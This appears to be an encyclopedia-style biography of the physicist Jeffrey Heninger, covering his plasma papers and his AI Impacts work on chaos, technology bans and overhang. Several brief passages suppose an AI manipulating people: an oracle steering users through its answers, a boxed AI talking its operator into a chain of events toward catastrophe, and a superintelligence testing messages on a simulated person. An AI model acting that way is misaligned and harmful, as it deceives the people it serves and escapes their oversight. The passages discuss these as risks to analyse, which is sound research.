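# Jeffrey Heninger: From Plasma Physics to AI Impacts and MATS

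## What did Jeffrey Heninger work on as a physicist?

Jeffrey Heninger is a plasma physicist who moved into research on the future of artificial intelligence. Around the end of 2022 he joined AI Impacts, a research group co-founded by Katja Grace that studies questions relevant to decisions about AI. He wrote there about chaos theory and how societies have treated other technologies. He now manages research at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors.

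### Plasma, fusion and chaos

A plasma is a gas so hot that electrons and nuclei move separately. Stars are made of plasma, and so is the fuel in a fusion experiment. Its particles are electrically charged, so they respond to electric and magnetic fields and change those fields as they move. Each particle is therefore subject to the combined force of many others at a distance, whereas the molecules of an ordinary gas mostly affect one another by colliding.

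Fusion power would generate electricity by joining light nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must be extremely hot for them to get close enough to join, and at that temperature it must not touch a wall. The most studied design, the tokamak, holds the plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. Physicists rate an experiment by Q, the energy released by fusion divided by the energy put into the fuel. The Joint European Torus, a tokamak in Britain, reached a Q of 0.67. A power plant has to do much better than break even, because the rest of the plant wastes energy. AI Impacts' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems is the Same Scale as OpenAI* puts the usual target at Q above 5 (though its footnote inverts the ratio). Nobody has yet achieved fusion power commercially.

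Chaos is behaviour in which tiny differences in a system's starting state grow exponentially, so long-range prediction fails. If the error in a forecast grows tenfold every week, measuring the starting state ten times more accurately extends the useful forecast by one week, and measuring it a thousand times more accurately extends it by only three. Turbulent fluids and plasmas behave this way, and Heninger later applied the idea to the limits of what an AI could predict.

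### The University of Texas

Heninger wrote two papers with Philip Morrison, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin. Both papers give the two men's affiliation as the university's physics department and Institute for Fusion Studies. Morrison's faculty profile, *Philip Morrison*, lists his subjects as nonlinear plasma dynamics, Hamiltonian dynamics and fluid mechanics, and both papers fall within them. Heninger also presented conference posters in 2017 and 2018.

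The evidence for a doctorate is weaker. According to a secondary database that cites AI Impacts, Heninger has a physics PhD from Texas on chaos, turbulence and fusion. This fits his affiliation, but the dissertation's title, year and supervisor remain unconfirmed. Morrison is the obvious guess for supervisor, though neither paper identifies him as such. Neither paper is about chaos, so they support only the plasma part of the database's description.

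### Taking the electric field out of the equation

In *An integral transform technique for kinetic systems with collisions* (*Physics of Plasmas*, 2018), Heninger and Morrison studied the old problem of what happens to a small electric wave in a plasma.

Nobody can follow every particle, so the theory works with a distribution function, which gives the density of particles at each position and velocity. Two equations govern it. The Vlasov equation carries the particles along and lets the electric field accelerate them, and the Poisson equation works out that field from the charge present at each place. To linearize the pair, one starts from a uniform plasma with velocity distribution $f_0(v)$, adds a slight ripple with wavenumber $k$ (a larger $k$ means a shorter wave), and ignores products of small quantities. The ripple among particles of velocity $v$, written $f_k$, then obeys the following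 equation, in which $f_0'$ stands for the slope $df_0/dv$:

$$\partial_t f_k + ikv\,f_k - \frac{i\,\omega_P^2}{k}\,f_0'(v)\int f_k(v')\,dv' = 0.$$

The first term is the rate of change. The second is advection, in which particles carry the ripple along at their own speed. The third is the effect of the electric field, with a strength that depends on the plasma frequency $\omega_P$, the natural frequency at which the electrons oscillate. This last term causes the difficulty because it contains an integral over all velocities. Particles of every speed contribute to the field, so the equation for one velocity involves all the others.

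Waves governed by this equation die away even though it contains no friction. The effect takes its name, Landau damping, from Lev Landau, who analysed it in 1946. Fast particles run ahead of slow ones, and a ripple that begins in step across all velocities falls out of step. The field depends on the sum over velocities, and the contributions to that sum increasingly cancel. The distribution function itself does not decay. It develops finer and finer stripes in velocity. (The stripes become finer in proportion to the time elapsed, so this is not chaos, where the growth would be exponential.)

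The G-transform is a change of variables that removes the field term exactly. Morrison had introduced it in the 1990s, at first with Dieter Pfirsch, so Heninger did not invent the tool; the new work in 2018 was to add collisions and to carry the method over to strongly magnetised plasmas. The transform rests on the Hilbert transform $H$, which replaces a function's value at $v$ with a weighted sum of its values everywhere else:

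$$H[g](v) = \frac{1}{\pi}\,\mathrm{P}\!\!\int \frac{g(u)}{u-v}\,du, \qquad G[g](v) = \epsilon_R(v)\,g(v) + \epsilon_I(v)\,H[g](v).$$

The P means that the integral is taken symmetrically around $u = v$, where the fraction becomes infinite. The undisturbed plasma determines the two coefficients, $\epsilon_I = -\pi(\omega_P^2/k^2)\,df_0/dv$ and $\epsilon_R = 1 + H[\epsilon_I]$.

To solve the equation, Heninger and Morrison apply the inverse transform to every term. They write $g_k$ for the transformed ripple and $u$ for the new velocity variable. The time derivative passes through unchanged. The advection term becomes $iku\,g_k$ plus a leftover, because taking a Hilbert transform and multiplying by velocity give slightly different results in different orders. With $|\epsilon|^2 = \epsilon_R^2 + \epsilon_I^2$, the leftover is

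$$-\,ik\,\frac{\epsilon_I}{\pi|\epsilon|^2}\int f_k\,dv.$$

In the field term, $df_0/dv$ is just $\epsilon_I$ times a constant, and the inverse transform of $\epsilon_I$ is $\epsilon_I/|\epsilon|^2$. The whole field term therefore turns into the same expression with a plus sign, and the two cancel. What remains is pure advection:

$$\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial t} + iku\,g_k = 0, \qquad g_k(u,t) = g_k(u,0)\,e^{-ikut}.$$

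Each value of $u$ now evolves independently. Applying G to this solution gives the answer in the original variables. Landau damping reappears at this step because the integral of a smooth function multiplied by an ever faster oscillation tends to zero (the Riemann–Lebesgue lemma).

### Collisions and the shielding term

Real particles also collide. To represent this, the paper adds the Fokker–Planck operator to the right-hand side of the original equation:

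$$\mathcal{C}[f_k] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu v_t^2\,\partial_v^2 f_k + \nu\,\partial_v(v f_k),$$

where $\nu$ is the collision frequency and $v_t$ the typical thermal speed. The second derivative smears out differences between neighbouring velocities, much as heat spreads along a metal bar. The operator as a whole conserves the number of particles and pushes the plasma towards the bell-shaped distribution of thermal equilibrium.

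Collisions are usually rare, but they can't be treated as a small correction here, because Landau damping keeps making the stripes in velocity finer. Finer stripes have a larger second derivative, so eventually even a tiny $\nu$ matters.

The G-transform is harder to use on this fuller equation because it does not quite commute with the collision operator. The inverse transform still removes the electric field from the left-hand side, but the right-hand side now contains the collision operator plus extra terms, which Heninger and Morrison collectively call the shielding term. The shielding term describes how the field and the collisions affect each other, and it couples all velocities again. They acknowledge that the new equation looks more complicated than the old one at first sight.

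They drop the shielding term because it has at most a first derivative, while the collision operator has a second. Every part of the shielding term carries the small factor $\nu$, so it is negligible while the distribution is smooth. Once fine stripes appear, terms with more derivatives grow faster, so collisions far outweigh shielding by the time the right-hand side matters. This reasoning also depends on the Hilbert transform preserving scale, so that fine structure in the old variable remains equally fine in the new one.

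A numerical run supports this. Heninger and Morrison solved the simplified equation in MATLAB on a grid of 200 positions by 200 velocities, then computed how large the missing term would have been on that solution. It stayed at least ten times smaller than the dominant term throughout. The run checked consistency for one set of parameters, but did not compare the result with a solution of the full equation. It also shows why the transform is useful. In the original variables, the electric field term was about as large as advection at early times, so simply dropping it to get an easier equation would have been wrong.

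If one also keeps only the second derivative from the collision operator, the remaining equation has an exact solution. For a bell-shaped initial ripple, the time for the disturbance to fall to about 37% of its initial size is roughly

$$t_D = \left(\frac{6}{k^2 v_t^2\,\nu}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Because of the cube root, the disturbance lasts only ten times longer when collisions are a thousand times rarer. In the numerical run, the decay time was 1.15 units, compared with 10 units for collisions alone. Damping the distribution function requires both advection, which makes the stripes, and diffusion, which then removes them.

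Heninger and Morrison cared most about applying the G-transform to strongly magnetised plasmas, such as those in tokamaks. In these plasmas, particles circle tightly around the magnetic field lines, so physicists can average over the circling and keep only the velocity along the field. A slightly modified G-transform removes the electric field in that direction while leaving the turbulent, nonlinear part of the equations unchanged. Heninger and Morrison also used this method to derive a new set of fluid equations, but admitted that they had no intuition yet for what the new variables meant. At the time, they were working on adding the transform to existing simulation codes.

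### Magnetic monopoles

The second paper, *Hamiltonian Nature of Monopole Dynamics* (Heninger and Morrison, 2018), is shorter and more abstract. It examines whether classical electromagnetism with magnetic monopoles still has the mathematical form that physicists expect of a fundamental theory. A magnetic monopole would be an isolated north or south pole. Searches have found no convincing example, but theories that unify the forces of nature tend to predict them.

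That form is the Hamiltonian one. It requires an energy function $\mathcal{H}$ and a rule, the Poisson bracket, that combines any two quantities into a third. The rate of change of any quantity $F$ is its bracket with the energy, $\{F,\mathcal{H}\}$. Not every rule will do. For any three quantities, the bracket must satisfy the Jacobi identity:

$$\{\{F,G\},H\}+\{\{G,H\},F\}+\{\{H,F\},G\}=0.$$

If this condition fails, no change of coordinates, even a local one, can put the system into the standard position-and-momentum form. The system also has no Lagrangian action principle (the rule that nature makes a certain quantity stationary), which is the starting point for most fundamental theories. The usual methods for turning a classical theory into a quantum one no longer work either.

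For a plasma of ordinary charges the identity holds, because magnetic field lines never begin or end. Monopoles are places where they do. When Heninger and Morrison computed the left-hand side with monopoles present, they found that it vanishes in general only if, for every species of particle $s$,

$$e_s\,\nabla\cdot B = g_s\,\nabla\cdot E,$$

with $e_s$ the electric charge and $g_s$ the magnetic charge. One way to meet the condition is for all particles to have the same ratio of magnetic to electric charge. But then a redefinition of the fields makes the magnetic charge disappear, and the theory is ordinary electromagnetism in disguise.

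The other possible way to save the theory involves one electron and one monopole. In that case the identity fails only when the two are at exactly the same point, so the theory would be safe if they could never meet. But classically they can meet, because an electron heading straight for a stationary monopole moves along the field lines, so no magnetic force acts on it and it passes right through. In his 1931 quantum theory of monopoles, Paul Dirac avoided this problem by assuming, in effect, that the two never coincide. Heninger and Morrison say that this assumption needs a justification.

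Physicists had known for decades that monopoles cause trouble in quantum theory, and Lainz, Sardón and Weinstein (2019), in *Plasma in Monopole Background Is Not Twisted Poisson*, note that many earlier works had already found the Jacobi identity failing. Heninger and Morrison make the narrower claim that the difficulty in the quantum theory comes from the classical one. Some brackets that break the Jacobi identity do so in a controlled way that preserves part of the geometry, and mathematicians call this weaker structure "twisted Poisson". The bracket for a single charged particle among monopoles has this structure. Lainz and colleagues extended the plasma result by constructing an example in which the bracket for a whole plasma does not.

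### The "trying-to-get-fusion industry"

Heninger (2025) wrote in *Racing Towards Fusion and AI*, a post on the public forum LessWrong, that he worked in "the trying-to-get-fusion industry" before AI policy. He named no employer. He may have meant a company or the Texas institute, since he writes of universities, national laboratories and the more academic start-ups as one community. Most of the post compares the culture of fusion companies with that of AI companies, but it also gives some of his views on fusion itself.

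He thinks that Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which an MIT group founded in 2018, is the organisation closest to building a fusion power plant, because of the superconductor in its magnets. MIT researchers learned to make high-temperature superconductor as a strong metal-backed tape, and magnets wound from it can produce fields twice as strong as those planned for ITER, the large international tokamak. By his account, doubling the field cuts a reactor's necessary volume and its cost by a factor of eight. That made a first reactor affordable for private investors.

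Heninger also answers a common objection, that tokamaks have had decades to prove themselves and have not. He grants that this is "sort of true" because no existing tokamak will make a working power plant. But a successful one needs either to be much larger, like ITER, or to have a much stronger field, like SPARC, the first CFS experiment, and nobody has yet tested a tokamak at that scale. Lessons from the smaller machines apply far better to SPARC than they would to an entirely new design. This seems a fair reply on the physics, but it is less informative about cost. Heninger wrote in the comments that nobody can know how costs will change between the first fusion plant and the thousandth.

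In the same post, he mentions a review he wrote a few years earlier of the book *The Future of Fusion Energy* and says he still endorses the review's conclusions and most of its predictions.

SPARC has since fallen behind schedule. In its post on CFS, AI Impacts expected the machine to be complete in 2025 and was unsure whether Q would pass 1 in 2025 or 2026. According to Mentat's *The fusion scoreboard*, a curated energy page, CFS installed the first of SPARC's 18 main magnets only in January 2026. With roughly three-quarters of the machine assembled, people at the company were moving the date for net energy to 2027.

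## How did he come to AI Impacts, and what did he argue there about chaos?

No known source gives Heninger's reasons for leaving fusion for AI Impacts. The exact date of the move is also unclear, because he was writing for the group before it finished hiring him.

### AI Impacts in late 2022

AI Impacts publishes most of its research as reference pages, which its staff revise as they learn more. In early 2023 they moved all of these pages to a public wiki (AI Impacts, 2023). Shorter and more speculative pieces go on a blog.

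AI Impacts grew from two full-time staff to seven in 2022 and had more than 250 applicants, according to its year-end update (Stewart and Grace, 2022). Rick Korzekwa had become director, and Katja Grace, the lead researcher, kept a veto over how he ran the organisation. The update lists Zach Stein-Perlman, Aysja Johnson and Heninger as new research analysts, though the group was still "in the process of hiring" Heninger on 22 December. It had about $662,000, enough for five to eight months, and needed at least another $395,000 to get through 2023.

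Stewart and Grace already credit Heninger with one finished research project, on sudden jumps in the altitude record for manned flight. He also had two projects under way with Johnson. One was a set of historical case studies of people who turned down a tempting technology. The other was about where a powerful AI should not be able to do much better than humans because of "computational irreducibility", the idea that the only way to find the outcome of some processes is to go through every step. The chaos project of the following spring probably grew out of this second project.

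### The "general factor of doom"

AI Impacts' *Sitemap* for 2022 shows that two of Heninger's posts appeared on the blog before the December update. One describes an experiment at a work retreat, where AI Impacts staff used Manifold Markets, a site for betting on future events, to help plan their evenings.

The other post, *Against a General Factor of Doom* (Heninger, 2022), is about how people form opinions on catastrophe. It begins with a survey of climate experts, in which those who expected severe damage and had little confidence in current efforts were more opposed to geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. This seemed backwards to Heninger, since they had the most reason to want other options. He guessed that people first form an overall view of how bad the future looks (the "general factor of doom") and then answer particular questions to match. He suspected that AI safety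 researchers do the same. He listed nine questions, such as when artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) will arrive, how hard it is to teach an AI values, and how hard it is to enforce rules on AI research. He thought it would be surprising if the right answers to all nine were equally gloomy, and that people should answer each one separately before estimating the chance of disaster. He admitted that he had only a vague impression that the answers were correlated. When he checked a few pairs of answers in an AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, he saw no correlation, though these were not the people he had in mind.

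Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, replied to Heninger on LessWrong that some of these answers ought to be correlated. If AGI comes soon and then improves quickly, the world has less time to prepare and correct mistakes, so disaster is more likely. Korzekwa defended the post with other examples. Someone who expects AGI to arrive suddenly has no obvious reason to believe that computing costs will keep falling on trend, or that narrow AI hardly matters, yet the same people seemed to hold all of these views. Kokotajlo basically agreed, and thought someone should measure the correlation. Another reader had a simpler explanation for the climate survey: experts who want emissions cuts see geoengineering as a rival policy. That makes Heninger's opening example much weaker evidence, but his proposed survey of safety researchers would still be a fair test.

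### Twelve bounces of a pinball

The chaos project came out in March and April 2023 as a background report, two wiki pages and three blog posts. Heninger (2023) worked through its simplest example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*.

He imagined a flat, frictionless table with three round disks of radius $R$ at the corners of a triangle, separated by gaps of length $L$. The ball loses no speed when it bounces. The player controls only the launch and tries to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

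Suppose that the ball is heading along a line that misses the centre of a disk by a distance $b$. It hits the disk at a point where the surface is tilted by an angle $\theta$, with $b = R\sin\theta$. Now imagine a second launch, parallel to the first but shifted sideways by a tiny amount $db_0$. It hits at a slightly different angle, and the difference $d\theta$ satisfies $db_0 = R\cos\theta\,d\theta$. A ball leaves the disk at the same angle at which it arrived, so its direction changes by $2\theta$, and the two paths now diverge by $2\,d\theta$. They travel at least a distance $L$ to the next disk, by which time their separation is

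$$db_1 \;\ge\; 2L\,d\theta \;=\; \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db_0 \;\ge\; \frac{2L}{R}\,db_0.$$

With $R = 2$ cm and $L = 5$ cm, the uncertainty grows at least fivefold at each bounce. Five to the 12th power is about 244 million, so an initial uncertainty the width of an atom, about $10^{-10}$ metres, grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the next disk in the middle while another that started an atom's width away missed it.

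More intelligence would not help, because the calculation is simple geometry and the player lacks information about where the ball started. Aiming a hundred times more precisely gains fewer than three bounces. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence with better cameras and machining might beat humans at predicting what happens after eight bounces, but even that would require an aim accurate to about 60 nanometres.

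Heninger justifies the atomic limit with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. But the principle alone doesn't set the limit at that scale. A steel pinball weighs about 80 grams, and for something that heavy the principle would allow a much finer aim, enough to predict roughly 22 bounces. The vibrating atoms on the surfaces of the ball and the disks would make the prediction fail well before then. Heninger's argument still works with any limit on precision, because the error grows exponentially, and even 22 bounces is not many.

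Heninger himself points out that some people are nonetheless very good at pinball. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and brings it back, so the ball spends little time in the chaotic part of the table. He concludes that chaos limits players' skill there and leads them to favour the predictable parts.

Critics on LessWrong thought the professional players refuted him. The most forceful critic objected that Heninger had promised to show a limit on skill but had proved only a limit on prediction. According to this critic, good players can keep a ball in play for days and stop because they are tired, and their scores would be the same if the calculation had given 120 bounces or 1,200. The critic also pointed to tokamaks, which come from Heninger's own field of plasma physics. The plasma in them is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds,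 but fast and fairly simple control systems hold it in place. A player who really needed a high score could also use a magnet or open the back of the machine.

The critics are right about skill, because Heninger's result holds for a ball that nobody touches between bounces, and a good player avoids depending on such a ball. A later reviewer on the forum largely agreed, accepting the mathematics but rejecting the inference that motion that can't be predicted can't be controlled.

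### A ceiling on prediction

Heninger and Johnson (2023) make the general argument in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. They define a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics, and they question the common assumption that it would vastly outperform humans at almost everything. Part of that assumption's appeal goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that a sufficiently vast intellect that knew every force and position at one instant could calculate the entire future.

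Laplace's intellect needs perfect information, which nobody can have. Instruments have finite precision, computer simulations make rounding errors, and outside forces disturb any system that is not completely isolated. Thermal and quantum noise add uncertainty at small scales. Engineering can reduce some of these uncertainties but not all. In most systems, an approximate starting point still gives an approximately correct forecast, but in a chaotic system the remaining uncertainty eventually grows until no intelligence can reliably predict the details. Extra intelligence therefore brings diminishing returns on any task that depends on those details.

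Weather is the standard example. Simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten days they do worse than the historical average for the place and season. The average remains a decent guide, and Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might be better than humans at finding such statistical patterns. But statistical prediction can also fail, because a system's statistics can drift unpredictably, or the system can settle into quite different kinds of behaviour depending on how it started.

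These limits still allow machines to outperform humans at some tasks. Heninger and Johnson compare three games in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), one of the two AI Impacts wiki pages. Humans already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no machine can do better. Chess can be played much better than humans play it, as computers have shown since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan the next move if the ball will bounce more than a few times first.

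One reader of the omniscience post agreed with its title but thought it had little bearing on how far a machine could surpass people. He imagined an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually capable humans, all cooperating at a hundred times normal speed. Such a system could not forecast next month's weather but would still be far ahead of humanity. This seems correct, and Heninger and Johnson say something similar. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman had argued in 2022 that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, so humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. Their evidence included Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive scores than mayors and chief executives. Heninger and Johnson thought the conclusion unlikely, because humans are bad at many things that are perfectly predictable. In their view,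 the argument shows that the gap may be smaller than people expect, but not that it is close to zero.

Another reader saw no useful limit in the post. The reader argued that people find ways to cope with weather they can't predict far ahead, and that intelligence is mainly a matter of steering events towards a goal, with forecasting only one means of doing that. Heninger restated the point as a claim that the limits would matter more for an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, than for other kinds of AI. He did not say whether he accepted it. The first reply to him was that an oracle can also steer events, by choosing answers that lead people to serve its goal. The second was that people could ask an aligned oracle, one that is really trying to help, for a plan instead of an impossible forecast, and it would look for a plan that did not rely on unpredictable events.

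Given the second reply, the original argument has little bearing on planning. A plan fails because of chaos only if every workable version of it depends on something unpredictable, and Heninger and Johnson do not show this for any goal that matters.

A separate critic, considering AI takeover, argued that chaos also limits humans, who still manage to plan and build. Chaos could stop a superintelligence from outwitting humanity only if people had already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting. Nobody has shown that, and anyone who tried would also have to explain why human science would not soon stop making progress.

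### Are people chaotic?

The argument would matter more if the human brain were unpredictable, since an AI would have to deal with people whatever it planned. For AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), the other wiki page, Heninger and Johnson collected evidence of chaos at every scale from molecules to societies. Much of it comes from a 2003 review by the neuroscientists Korn and Faure.

Single neurons can behave chaotically. The best experiments used the squid's giant nerve fibre, which is unusually easy to work with because it is about half a millimetre thick. Depending on voltage and chemistry, the fibre can be steady, fire in a regular rhythm or fire chaotically, though some of the experimental conditions were very different from those in a living animal.

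The senses provide clearer cases. When researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamander larvae and humans fewer than nine times a second, every flash produced the same response. Above nine flashes a second, the response repeated only every second flash, and above 12 only every fourth. Above 15, it became chaotic. Repeated doubling of the interval before a pattern repeats is a well-known route into chaos. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic, but it switches to a regular rhythm when the animal meets a smell it has learned. Each learned smell has a different rhythm.

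The evidence is weakest for the brain as a whole. Electrodes on the scalp pick up signals from millions of neurons at once, and researchers disagree about whether the irregular signal from a healthy brain is chaos or noise. Epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, and during one the uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. AI Impacts calls the overall answer "less clear than we had hoped" because at almost every scale, both chaotic and orderly behaviour seem possible.

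A lot depends on whether the chaos forms an unbroken chain from atoms up to behaviour. Computers are designed to break this chain. Each bit is either 0 or 1, so small disturbances in the circuit have no effect on the program. If some level of the brain works similarly, atomic noise averages out there and never affects what a person does. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that the chain is unbroken in at least some part of the brain, some of the time, but they have no direct evidence. They cite quantum effects in photosynthesis and in the magnetic sense of birds, but know of nothing similar in the human brain.

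The chain also affects whether anyone could steer a person. An unpredictable system may still be controllable if someone can keep nudging it back on course before the errors grow too large. If the chain in the brain is unbroken, the nudges would have to be atomic in size, come more than once a second, and reach the right places inside the skull. This is a good argument against *complete* control over a person, though ordinary persuasion requires much less.

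### Brain copies and manipulation

Heninger and Johnson draw two main consequences for AI. The first concerns whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed simulation of a brain on a computer. Researchers have used it to set an upper limit on the difficulty of AGI, since a good enough copy of a brain should be able to do whatever the brain does. The estimates collected by AI Impacts run from $10^{11}$ to $10^{43}$ calculations per second, depending mostly on how much detail the copy needs. Chaos increases the detail needed. If a neuron amplifies tiny disturbances, the simulation has to include its proteins, and if the proteins do the same, it has to include their atoms. Even a perfect copy would stop matching the original within about a second.

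However, a copy could drift away from the original and still think like a person. Chaos would prevent this only if it did something essential in the brain that a computer can't reproduce. Heninger and Johnson find this plausible because chaos is so common in animal brains that evolution would probably have removed it if it were useless. A reader replied that a random number generator could do the same job, because chaos has no dependable effects beyond supplying randomness. The reader argued that whatever lets people reach the Moon must rest on regular principles, which a programmer could use too. The reply is persuasive, though it does not settle what the brain uses chaos for. Emulation gives only an upper limit on how hard it is to build AGI, so its difficulty matters little if there is an easier way.

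The second consequence concerns manipulation. A superintelligence might simulate a particular person, test thousands of messages on the simulation, and send the most effective one. That fails if the simulation stops matching the person within a second. Heninger and Johnson suggest that the best available model of a person may be the rough intuition people already have about one another, which would make humans harder to "hack" than some fear. They say they have not done an obvious check, which is to look at how well the most effective human brainwashing works. One reader objected that people manipulate each other all the time without simulating anyone. Another was mildly reassured, reasoning that if an AI had to keep correcting its influence over someone, that person might recover after a few days away from it.

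Heninger and Johnson had already conceded several points on the AI Impacts page. Many of the systems people care about have so many variables that it is hard to prove they are chaotic. Engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or make it irrelevant, and sometimes they can choose which chaotic pattern a system follows. So only some chaotic systems are truly unpredictable. These concessions cover much of what the critics said about pinball.

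The page describes one scenario that chaos rules out. An AI locked in a box says something to its operator, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone, and this starts a long chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could foresee so many steps. Heninger and Johnson add that few people's worries about AI depend on this story, which they had heard in conversation but never found in writing.

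## What did he conclude from the history of other technologies?

Heninger spent most of his first year at AI Impacts on historical case studies, which he says were the reason the group hired him. Many arguments about AI policy rest on a general claim about technology or politics, for example that a banned technology catches up as soon as the ban ends. Heninger tested such claims against past cases where they should already have come true. This works only if enough past cases resemble AI, and most disputes about his conclusions are over whether they do.

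### Does a pause lead to a jump?

In 2023, some people who worried about AI opposed pausing it because of "hardware overhang". If governments banned all progress in AI capabilities for five years, chips would keep improving in the meantime. Once governments lifted the ban completely, developers could immediately train much larger systems than before, and capabilities would leap back towards the old trend. The overhang is the gap between what AI can do under the ban and what it could do without one. A sudden leap might be worse than steady growth because safety researchers would have less time to work with the most advanced systems.

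In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Heninger looked for the same pattern in other technologies and summarized his answer to the title question as "No." He was looking for a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause such as war or regulation, and then rapid growth back to the trend, driven by some input that had kept improving. He went through several hundred graphs, mostly from AI Impacts' 21 case studies of technological progress and a Santa Fe Institute database with 135 entries.

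The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to more urgent work, and did not properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. Engineers had developed the jet engine in the intervening years, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. Speeds rose very fast for two years, almost reaching the pre-war trend, and then progress stopped again. Heninger adds that fast cars have little economic or military value. In a more important field, someone might have used the new engine sooner, which would have made progress smoother.

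Progress in optical cables stalled and then fully returned to trend, which looks even more like overhang on a graph. But the stall came from the technology itself, because one new generation of cable needed three design changes at once, while most needed only one. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, each with a new kind of machine, so neither case is much evidence about the effects of a ban. The Prohibition of alcohol in the United States (1920–1933) was a real ban that was fully reversed, but Heninger could not find comparable production costs from before and after. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper to make.

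He suggests several reasons for the lack of examples. Governments rarely end a ban completely, since the coalition that won it still exists and the industry that opposed it is weaker. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, who may not return quickly. AI is one of the main markets for advanced chips, so a ban on AI would slow progress in chips too. Lost talent and slower chip progress would make any jump smaller. The persistence of bans makes a clean ending unlikely, but it is not evidence of what would follow one.

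The biggest weakness is that Heninger describes in detail only two real tests, cases where an outside obstacle halted a technology's progress and later went away. One showed a partial jump, and the other lacks the necessary data. He mentions many other pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but does not say how many had an outside cause.

Readers in the LessWrong discussion of the overhang post suggested more cases. One proposed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships between the world wars. By that reader's count, American aircraft carrier strength grew about eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger looked into it and consulted a naval history blogger. The available figures seemed to show overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but for no other great power, and he judged them too unreliable to use. He also thought that a navy's size mostly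 reflects the international situation, which is a good reply because a country at war with Japan would have built many carriers with or without the treaty.

Another reader thought nuclear power was already in overhang, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors and hardly anyone has built them. Heninger had used nuclear power as evidence for his own side, because its advocates hope that lighter regulation would cut construction costs tenfold, whereas extending the 1960s trend to today would imply a millionfold cut. The reader also rejected the millionfold figure but expected some catch-up after a slow start, so they disagree mostly about how much catch-up counts as overhang.

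Heninger thinks overhang remains plausible for AI but should not be the default expectation. He thinks progress after a pause would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. The evidence supports this conclusion only weakly.

### A 3% chance of doom

Heninger had already described his overall position in *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape* (September 2023). He had not followed AI or AI safety before joining AI Impacts. After almost a year there, he put the chance of AI doom at about 3%, which he called a gut feeling.

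Some of his reasons came from the chaos project. He also doubted that anyone could build an AI that does everything better than humans, because people choose their own goals and invent new skills. He thought an AI that could threaten humanity was more feasible, though still very difficult to build. He worried more about accidents than about an AI pursuing its own goals. He observed from history that computers had taken decades to go from the bottom to the top of the human range at the tasks they had mastered, that progress in a technology sometimes stops, and that information technology had done surprisingly little for productivity. He expected AI to become more impressive and more widespread without much material effect on most people's lives. AI's abilities have since grown much faster than this forecast implied.

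He still wanted to slow AI down or stop it. Even a 1% chance of killing everyone means 80 million expected deaths, and that figure understates the harm because humanity could recover from losing 1% of its population but not from extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear weapons and from climate change (the chance that they destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future) at about one in a thousand each. Heninger supported strong action on both, and thought AI deserved strict regulation and possibly a ban. He did not think governance was especially hard, because slowing a field is easier than separating its safe research from the dangerous kind, and countries often copy one another's rules.

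This case for caution holds even if his estimate of the danger is too low, since a greater danger is more reason for caution. But his claim that the world would lose little by waiting weakens if AI turns out to be powerful, because it relies on his argument that the same limits on AI that make doom unlikely also make a glorious future unlikely.

### Muddling along

The case for slowing AI would also weaken if stopping AI were dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought that a world without AI would more likely than not be "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century. In a debate about pausing AI, Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett feared that a lasting ban would need something like a global police state.

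Heninger's answer was AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (October 2023). He imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear power plants until 2023. That person might well predict a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a dictatorship. What actually happened is that regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were uneconomical, while other industries continued to grow. (Heninger admits in a footnote that the dates are not quite fair. One plant begun in 1973 was finished in 2016.)

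He lists other technologies that societies have held back with ordinary institutions, including geoengineering, genetic modification of humans, and vaccine trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Biological weapons are a mixed case, because the Soviet Union kept developing them after signing treaties against it. Heninger does not think bans happen by default, but he thinks a concerted effort can succeed without disrupting the rest of society. Innovation depends on a few cities with unusual concentrations of skill and money, and when regulation crushes innovation in one of them, the work usually does not just move abroad. AI software is easy to copy and researchers can work remotely, but only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and the large quantities needed for training are easy to track.

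Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Muddling Along* raised several objections:

- The list leaves out bans that failed. The critic thought that these tend to involve things people can make cheaply and in secret. This is a serious problem for the analogy, because better algorithms could eventually let people build dangerous AI on ordinary computers. Heninger expected algorithmic progress to slow sharply during a long ban, as talent and money left the field.
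- Cheap surveillance drones may soon make much more thorough policing possible, so past bans cannot show that a future one would stay mild. This weakens the historical argument, but it doesn't show that a ban on AI would be the cause of the surveillance.
- A 50-year ban might itself be a dystopia for people who would die of old age before it ended. Heninger's history cannot settle this, because it depends on how one weighs their lives against the risk of extinction.
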